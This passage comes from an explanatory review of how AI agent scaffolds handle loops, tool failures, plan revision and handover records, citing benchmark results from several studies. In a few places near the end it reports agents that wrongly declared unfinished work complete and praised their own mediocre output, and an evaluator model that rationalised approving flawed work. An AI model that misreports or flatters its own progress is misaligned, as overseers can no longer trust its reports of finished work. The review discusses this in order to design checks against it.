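The result for the small model suggests that loops were mostly a symptom of its failures. Before training, it failed 85 per cent of runs with a loop and 68 per cent of runs without one. If the loops had caused that 17-point gap, removing them from about half of all runs should have raised the success rate by almost 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. The larger model gained 7.1 points, so loops may do more harm to an agent that could otherwise finish the task.

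Training also cut the small model's average run from 15 steps to fewer than 5, and a shorter run has fewer chances to loop. If the chance of a loop at each step had stayed the same, the shorter runs alone would have lowered the loop rate to about 23 per cent. Some runs may also have ended before the agent had done enough work to succeed.

A version trained on a wider range of tasks looped less in four other settings, but its success rate rose slightly in two of them and fell slightly in the other two. In a simulation of school science experiments, it still looped in 83.5 per cent of runs.

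### Blocking a repeat or finding something better

A scaffold can block exact repeats of tool calls without any training. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, returning the earlier result whenever the agent repeated a call. The success rate was 25.3 per cent, almost the same as without the block. The agent still tried to repeat an earlier call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without it. The block saved some tool calls but gave the agent no new information to act on.

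In *Stop Going in Circles* (November 2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues tested whether an agent also needs help finding an alternative. They used Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. When Jev chose an action it had already taken twice in the same observed situation, the scaffold blocked the choice. A language model then took up to two actions before handing control back to Jev.

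In one household task, the agent had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. The language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Without this help, Jev had not finished by the 100-step limit.

Two control conditions blocked the repeated action without calling a language model. In one, Jev took its next-best action, and in the other, the scaffold removed the repeated action from the list and had Jev choose again. The table gives success rates with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model.

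| Policy | Household tasks | Map navigation | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Blocked, takes next-best action | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Blocked, chooses again | 82.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Blocked, language model helps | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |
| Language model throughout | 94.0% | 98% | 92% |

The better of the two controls produced about two-thirds of the total gain on household tasks and two-fifths on the other two. Blocking helped here because Jev had to choose another action from a short list. A coding agent has no such list, so after a block it could run a slightly different version of the same bad command.

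Blocking also removed nearly all the repeats but left most of the remaining tasks unsolved. In map navigation, Jev alone exceeded the repetition limit 5,462 times, and the two controls cut this to 42 and 37. The version with a language model still exceeded the limit 282 times but solved 35 more tasks out of 100, so ranking the methods by repeats would have put them in the wrong order.

The language model was also much better at these tasks than Jev, so its help might have raised the score regardless of timing. To test this, Yu and colleagues had GLM-5.3 step in at random moments for about the same total number of actions. Success in map navigation was 74 per cent with random help and 99 per cent when loops triggered it. In the cooking game, the figures were 75 and 86 per cent. But random help lasted only one action at a time, while loop-triggered help lasted two, which may explain part of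 the advantage.

The scaffold seemed to help less when it intervened later. On 60 further tasks, the agent succeeded 53 times when the scaffold allowed two identical actions before intervening and 47 times when it allowed three, a difference that could be due to chance.

A loop can also appear too late to serve as a warning. In the cooking game, a single wrong action can destroy an ingredient. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it made every choice, but only 83 when Jev acted by default. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev.

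Jev's loops are an example of too little revision, because Jev made the same choice whenever it saw the same situation. Missing records can't explain the loops, since the scaffold gave Jev the full history and a table of confirmed facts. Jev also had no written plan to keep changing.

### Failing to change course

Tool failures show more directly whether an agent changes course when it should. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks in which they could make a chosen tool fail. Some failures produced an error message, while others returned plausible-looking but wrong data, such as a negative stock count. Temporary failures affected only the first call, so a retry would work. After a permanent failure, the agent had to find another tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem.

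Retrying after an error is correct in some tasks and starts a loop in others. The first attempt looks the same in both cases, so the agent has to learn from the second attempt whether retrying helps.

The table gives success rates for two of the models, with a standard prompt and with one that warned the agent about possible failures.

| Model and prompt | No failure | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong data | Permanent wrong data |
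|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Wrong data did the most damage because the models treated it as correct and carried on. They replanned too little in these cases, and this failure often leaves no loop in the log. Agents also had difficulty with permanent errors, and they often got stuck in fruitless trial and error when a task offered many possible routes.

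With the warning, the models could recover from many failures that they would otherwise have missed or mishandled. The warning may slightly reduce success when nothing goes wrong. For Gemini, it lowered success by 2.5 percentage points on tasks without a failure and raised it by an average of about 20 points on tasks with one. At those rates, the warning raises overall success if more than about 11 per cent of tasks involve a tool failure. For Claude, the threshold is about 4 per cent.

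Larger models alone may not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that as models grew, their ability to recover from failures improved 3.66 times more slowly than their ability to carry out basic tasks. The tests provoke failures on purpose, so they don't show how often agents revise too little in ordinary work. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that recent agents' main problem is changing plans too often.

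### Finding the cause in a particular agent

To diagnose a loop, a designer needs the exact prompt, stored plan, result and temperature for each action, as well as the command. The scaffold should save all of these and mark any retry that its own code made without calling the model. Marking those retries would expose the kind of bug that Hou and colleagues found.

With these records, the designer can return to the point just before a repeat, change one thing and let the agent continue. Each run should start from the same saved copy of the files, so that the agent faces the same situation every time.

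| Change made before the repeat | Likely cause if the agent then makes progress |
|---|---|
| Put the missing result back in the prompt | Forgetting |
| Restore the earlier plan and forbid changes for ten steps | Changing plans too often |
| Mark the current plan as failed and require a different one | Keeping a failing plan |

The designer should measure progress, for example by counting the tests that pass, as well as whether the repeats stop. Jev's map navigation results show that these two measures can differ widely. The comparison should also include a version with an irrelevant note of similar length, since any change to the prompt might stop the repeats.

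Detecting a large effect takes few samples. If the agent would repeat a step 49 per cent of the time without a record, the chance of seeing no repeats in eight samples is about 0.5 per cent. But one loop may not be typical, so a designer would want to test several dozen loops.

When the causes combine, more than one change may work. If a summary leaves out the half-built cache, either restoring the record or forbidding changes of plan may stop the agent from switching. Restoring the record is the better fix because the agent can still abandon the cache if a test shows that it serves wrong prices.

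An agent that submits its first attempt leaves no repeated work to examine. To test whether it revises too little, a designer could require a second attempt using a different approach, then have people grade both without knowing which came first. If the second is often better, the agent is stopping too soon. To test for stale plans, the designer could remove the slow query from the checkout page halfway through a run and count how many more steps the agent spends on that query.

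## How much of a plan should survive a revision

When an agent discovers that the checkout page no longer runs the slow query, it still has to decide how much of its plan to change. It could delete one step or write a new plan. Writing a new plan may lead to a solution that a small edit would miss, but it may also discard steps that were still good.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a drastic revision that worked. An employee had Claude design a website for a Dutch art museum and revise it after each round of criticism. After nine rounds, Claude had a polished but predictable landing page. In the tenth, it scrapped that design and built a 3D room with art on the walls and doorways to other galleries. Small edits to the landing page would probably never have produced this. But the employee often preferred a middle version of a design to the last one, so an agent that starts again should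 keep a copy of its earlier work.

### Three ways to revise a trip

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of revising a travel itinerary when flights, hotels or attractions became unavailable. In 500 cases, one item became unavailable. A valid itinerary still existed in 375 of these, and in the other 125 the right response was to report that none did. In another 200 cases, two or three items became unavailable at once, and a valid itinerary always existed.

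- **Full replanning** used a language model once, to extract the traveller's requirements. A conventional solver then built a new itinerary without using the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair** used no language model. It treated the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks, found the step that had failed, and replanned a task that contained it. If that didn't work, it moved up to a larger task.
- **Direct editing** had a language model add, replace or delete individual items, with a limited number of attempts.

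The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The edits and the share kept are averages over successful revisions.

| Method | Items lost | Success | Edits | Itinerary kept | Tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | One | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 1,369 | 3.9 s |
| Hierarchical repair | One | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 0 | 2.0 s |
| Direct editing | One | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 23,469 | 13.0 s |
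| Full replanning | Two or three | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% | 1,594 | 4.5 s |
| Hierarchical repair | Two or three | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% | 0 | 2.3 s |
| Direct editing | Two or three | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% | 67,631 | 30.8 s |

When one item was lost, replanning and hierarchical repair differed by one success in 500, but replanning made more than six edits to fix that one problem. On the 346 trips that both methods fixed, replanning averaged 6.8 edits and repair averaged 1.0, so the gap isn't explained by one method having easier cases.

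Replanning's lead when several items were lost is less certain. Both methods fixed 167 of the 200 trips, only replanning fixed another 19, and only repair fixed another 11. The difference of eight trips could be due to chance. The lead also depended on the language model. Replanning succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 84.0 per cent with Qwen 3.8 Flash, both below repair.

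These counts suggest that trying repair first, and replanning only when repair fails, would work better than either method alone. An agent that did this could have fixed 197 of the 200 trips and would have kept about 84 per cent of the average itinerary. It would need a reliable way to recognise a failed repair. This would have been easy in 12 of the 22 failures, because the repair program reached its five-minute limit. Those timeouts account for 18 of the 20 seconds that repair took on average, so a shorter limit would save most of the time and probably lose few repairs.

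A small change to a plan can take a lot of computation. Direct editing used 17 times as many tokens as full replanning when one item was lost, and 42 times as many when several were lost. The editing model probably had to read the itinerary and the alternatives, while the replanner's model only had to interpret the request.

Yuan and colleagues warn that the methods differed in the feedback they received, the options they could consider, their use of language models and their budgets, as well as in the size of the revision. The repair program looked for replacements only for the lost items, so it was always likely to make few edits. Nothing in the replanner favoured the old bookings, even when several itineraries would have worked equally well. It might have kept far more of them if it had included them among its options and broken ties in their favour, as Zhang and colleagues' block-pushing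 controller could do with its old plan.

The test was also easier than most agents' work because Yuan and colleagues told each method which items had become unavailable, and no traveller had set off yet. A coding agent usually has to discover which step is no longer useful, and by then it has often finished some other steps.

### Checking a step without rewriting the plan

A prompt that asks for a new plan combines two questions: whether each step still serves the goal, and what should replace the steps that don't. A scaffold can ask them separately if it stores the reason for each step and the links between steps. It could work as follows:

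1. For each unfinished step, check whether its reason still holds, with a search or a test where possible. The model may answer yes, no or unclear and give its evidence, but it can't edit the plan yet.
2. If the answer is no, follow the links to find the steps that need this step's result and the steps that only prepare for it.
3. Check those steps as well, since some may still be useful.
4. Ask the model to revise only the steps that failed the check, with the goal and the rest of the plan in view.
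5. If no small revision works, allow the model to revise the larger task, and finally the whole plan.

The second stage has to follow links in both directions, because when a step loses its purpose, earlier steps can become pointless too. For example, if the agent planned to copy the database only to test the rewritten query, it no longer needs the copy once it drops the rewrite. Tewari follows links only forwards, from a broken step to later ones.

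Suppose the agent working on the checkout page has this plan when its colleague removes the slow query.

| Step | Status | Reason | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compress the product images | Finished | The page loads all of them | – |
| 2. Write a test for order totals | Finished | Later edits could break the totals | – |
| 3. Rewrite the slow query | Not started | The page waits for this query | Step 2 |
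| 4. Load the payment script only when a customer presses "Pay" | Not started | The page loads the script at once | Step 2 |
| 5. Remove unused styles | Not started | The page loads the whole style file | – |

A search of the page's code finds no call to the query, so step 3 fails the check. No later step needs step 3's result. Step 2 helped prepare for step 3, but step 4 needs the same test, so the agent keeps step 2. Steps 4 and 5 pass their own checks.

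The scaffold now prompts the model only about step 3. The model can delete that step or, if the colleague replaced the query with a slow call to another service, propose speeding up that call. The agent doesn't compress the images again or rewrite the test, and anyone waiting for step 4 can still rely on it.

Rewriting a whole plan might produce the same result as repairing part of it, but it gives the model more chances to introduce an error. Suppose one step in a 20-step plan is invalid, and the model has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling each sound step it rewrites. If it rewrites the whole plan, it has a 68 per cent chance (0.98¹⁹) of keeping all 19 sound steps intact. If it rewrites only the invalid step and three that depend on it, the chance rises to 94 per cent (0.98³).

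The check depends on the quality of the stored reasons. If the reason for step 3 were "the page runs this query", it would still hold after someone made the query fast. "The query takes a second of the page's loading time" is a better reason because the agent can measure it. Every step can also pass its own check while the plan falls short. If the remaining steps would save half a second and the target requires two, the agent needs a different plan, so the scaffold should occasionally check whether the remaining steps are enough.

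A scaffold can save time by checking only the reasons that a recent change could affect. *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the code that an agent has read. Its program maps which functions call which. After each edit, it flags the agent's stored copies of any code that the edit could have made out of date, and a small model decides what to drop and what to fetch.

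In 48 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, 73 per cent of the tokens in the agent's working history were no longer needed just before an edit, and most of those described code that had since changed. StateTape gave the highest success rate in every comparison, across six coding agents and three sets of tasks. However, it tracks only the agent's own edits, so a scaffold would also have to monitor other people's changes to detect that a colleague had removed the query.

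### How coding scaffolds record finished work

An agent can keep a plan's finished steps only if it knows about them in the next session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes Claude Opus 4.5 trying to build a complex web app over several sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. The agent often attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting the app to work again. Later in a project, it sometimes saw that much of the app existed and declared the job finished.

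Anthropic's scaffold uses a special first session to create three records:

- a list of the features the app needs, more than 200 in one example, each initially marked as failing
- a progress file in which each session notes what it has done
- a history of the code in Git, a program that stores every saved version

Later sessions read the progress file and the history, make some progress, and leave an update. The feature list guards against stopping too soon, because an agent can't mistake a half-built app for a finished one while most features are still marked as failing. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

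OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping a permanent conversation for each important piece of work, where past decisions and unfinished work can accumulate. Mastra's *Anatomy of a coding agent* warns that, without stored conversations, each session starts from nothing and the user has to explain the project again. The agent keeps producing output, so no crash alerts the user to the problem.

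These documents describe what developers do but don't measure how much repeated work the records prevent. The best design may also change as models improve. In a later post, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a fresh session with a handover file because it tended to wrap up early as its context window filled. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so the developers let it work in one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the work into stages but kept a planner and a separate evaluator.

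### Whether the records prevent repeated work

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) reports the most direct test. One agent began fixing a software bug, the researchers interrupted it, and a second agent took over from an identical copy of the files. The researchers varied only the information about the first agent's work. They used 181 interruption points from 75 tasks. The table gives results for two of the three models that took over. An "event" is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

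| What the second agent received | Qwen: median events | Qwen: solved | Devstral: median events | Devstral: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 | 52.5% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Written summary | 53 | 51.4% | 123 | 43.6% |
| Notes with fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% | 125 | 44.8% |

Every kind of record saved a lot of work, but the gains in solved tasks were smaller. With Qwen, only the full log gave a gain clearly larger than chance. The log was about nine times as long as either kind of notes at the start, but it still halved total token use because the agent had less to rediscover.

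Records helped most when the first agent had seen a test fail and started to respond. In those cases, the best record raised Devstral's success rate by 19 percentage points. The files show what the first agent changed but not what it tried without success, so a scaffold that records only finished steps would leave out some of the most useful information.

An automatic record can help within a single run too. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ledger, a program that logs which parts of each file an agent has read, what it has edited and which commands it has run. Before each action, Ledger shows the model a short summary and marks anything that may be out of date. If the agent tries to reread text that is still in its prompt and hasn't changed, Ledger points to the earlier copy instead of running the command. If the agent reruns a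 test without editing anything in between, Ledger allows it but adds a warning.

The researchers tested it on 500 real bug reports.

| Agent and model | Solved without Ledger | Solved with Ledger | Change in needless rereading | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% | 64.2% | −24% | −29% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 81.0% | −35% | −32% |
| OpenAI's Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% | 78.2% | −6% | −24% |

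Ledger left most of the needless rereading in place, especially in Codex. The higher success rates are more encouraging than the results of Chen and colleagues, whose block on repeated calls reduced the number of calls but didn't help a small model solve more tasks. Ledger also shows the model what it has already done, and the stronger models may have made better use of the steps they saved. Each configuration was run only once per bug, so the exact gains are uncertain.

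CarryOn, the scaffold that Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) describe in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, keeps separate records of finished and remaining work. The first describes each useful result, such as a half-edited presentation, and the conditions for reusing it. The second lists current goals and unresolved problems. On 40 long computer tasks, hiding the descriptions of finished work from Claude Opus 4.7 increased its calls by 24 per cent and cut its average score for partial completion from 55.9 to 44.6 per cent, which suggests that it repeated work. Hiding the goals and problems cut the score to 44.0 per cent but hardly changed the number of calls, and in this case the agent seems to have worked on the wrong things.

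The choice between repair and replanning also applies to an agent's records. CarryOn revises only the descriptions that new events affect. A version that followed the same principles but rewrote its whole summary each time scored 50.9 per cent, although it kept slightly more text. With only 40 tasks, the gap could be partly chance.

General information about a project is a poor substitute for a record of progress. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared different ways of supplying such information across 288 runs and found no measurable effect on whether the agents' code was correct. Most failures happened because the agents implemented the change badly, which the context files couldn't fix.

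### When the record is wrong

A record can also preserve a mistake. If the agent marks the order-total test as finished when the test doesn't cover discounts, it will rely on that record in later sessions and could break the discounts without noticing.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how such errors spread in a system that answers questions about long conversations. When the researchers inserted false values into its memory, 80 per cent were still there at the end, and the failure rate rose by 43 percentage points. The increase was 10 points when other records supported the right answer and 68 points when none did. The false record appeared as evidence in 97 per cent of the wrong answers.

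More capable models may not solve this on their own. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu, 2026) tested four models of several sizes with outdated notes when a tool always had the correct value. Larger models resisted a plain outdated note but were harmed most by one that looked more recent than it was. Adding information about each note helped every model but fully corrected only the larger ones. Resolving the conflict before the model saw the note corrected all four.

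If a step turns out to be wrong, the record should keep the failed attempt and state what still needs fixing. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that an agent does worse when its scaffold removes an error from the history but leaves its effects in place.

A scaffold can also make it harder to mark a step as finished. *MemTX* (2026) argues that agents shouldn't treat something as true just because another agent wrote it to memory. For a coding agent, "finished" could mean that a named test passed on a particular version of the code, and the scaffold could reopen the step when someone changes a file that the test covers. The agent that did the work shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is finished. Anthropic found that its agents praised their own mediocre work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making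 an agent critical of itself. Even the evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it found real faults and then rationalised approving the work.

Retesting a finished step can be worthwhile even when a fault is unlikely. If a test takes a minute and building on a faulty step would waste an hour, the agent should rerun the test whenever the chance of catching a fault is above 1 in 60.

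Some steps can't be redone safely. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt when another model takes over. If the second model starts again, it pays the invoice again, and if it treats the task as finished, it never sends the receipt.

Deng and colleagues' scaffold lists what is settled and what remains before the second model proposes anything. It checks that the proposal covers every remaining item, and counts an item as complete only when the live system confirms it. With GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5, it solved an average of 70.8 per cent of tasks across five sets, against 69.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone, at about a third of the price. In a separate audit, it identified 62 of 68 changes that the second model still had to make. They acknowledge that the scaffold can't recover an item that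 it left off the list. It also protects earlier choices even if they are no longer desirable, so it would need the kind of check described above to catch a stale subgoal.

### A comparison that would settle how much to keep

Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the revision along with much else, while KC and Budathoki held everything constant except the record. Combining the two designs would give a clearer answer. Researchers would interrupt a coding agent partway through a task, change something, and restart the same model from identical files with the same records and token limit. They would vary only how much of the old plan it had to keep:

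- everything except the invalid step
- everything except the invalid step and those linked to it
- finished work only
- nothing, but with the old plan in the prompt
- nothing, and with the old plan hidden

The last two conditions would show whether a replanning agent discards good steps because it is allowed to or because it can't see them. If the agent kept most of the good steps when shown the old plan, a scaffold might not need to forbid changes.

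The interruptions should vary too. In some runs, one step would lose its purpose, and in others, half the plan would fail or the goal would change. Some runs should include a finished step that the record wrongly marks as correct, because if finished work were always sound, a rule that protects it would look better than it is. In other runs, nothing relevant should change, so that the researchers can see how often each policy disturbs a good plan. Besides measuring success, the researchers would count finished steps the agent repeated, sound steps it dropped and useless steps it kept.

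The experiment would have to be larger than the travel test. Replanning and repair gave different outcomes on 15 per cent of the trips with several items lost. If two policies gave different outcomes that often, researchers would need about 730 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of four percentage points, but Yuan and colleagues had 200.
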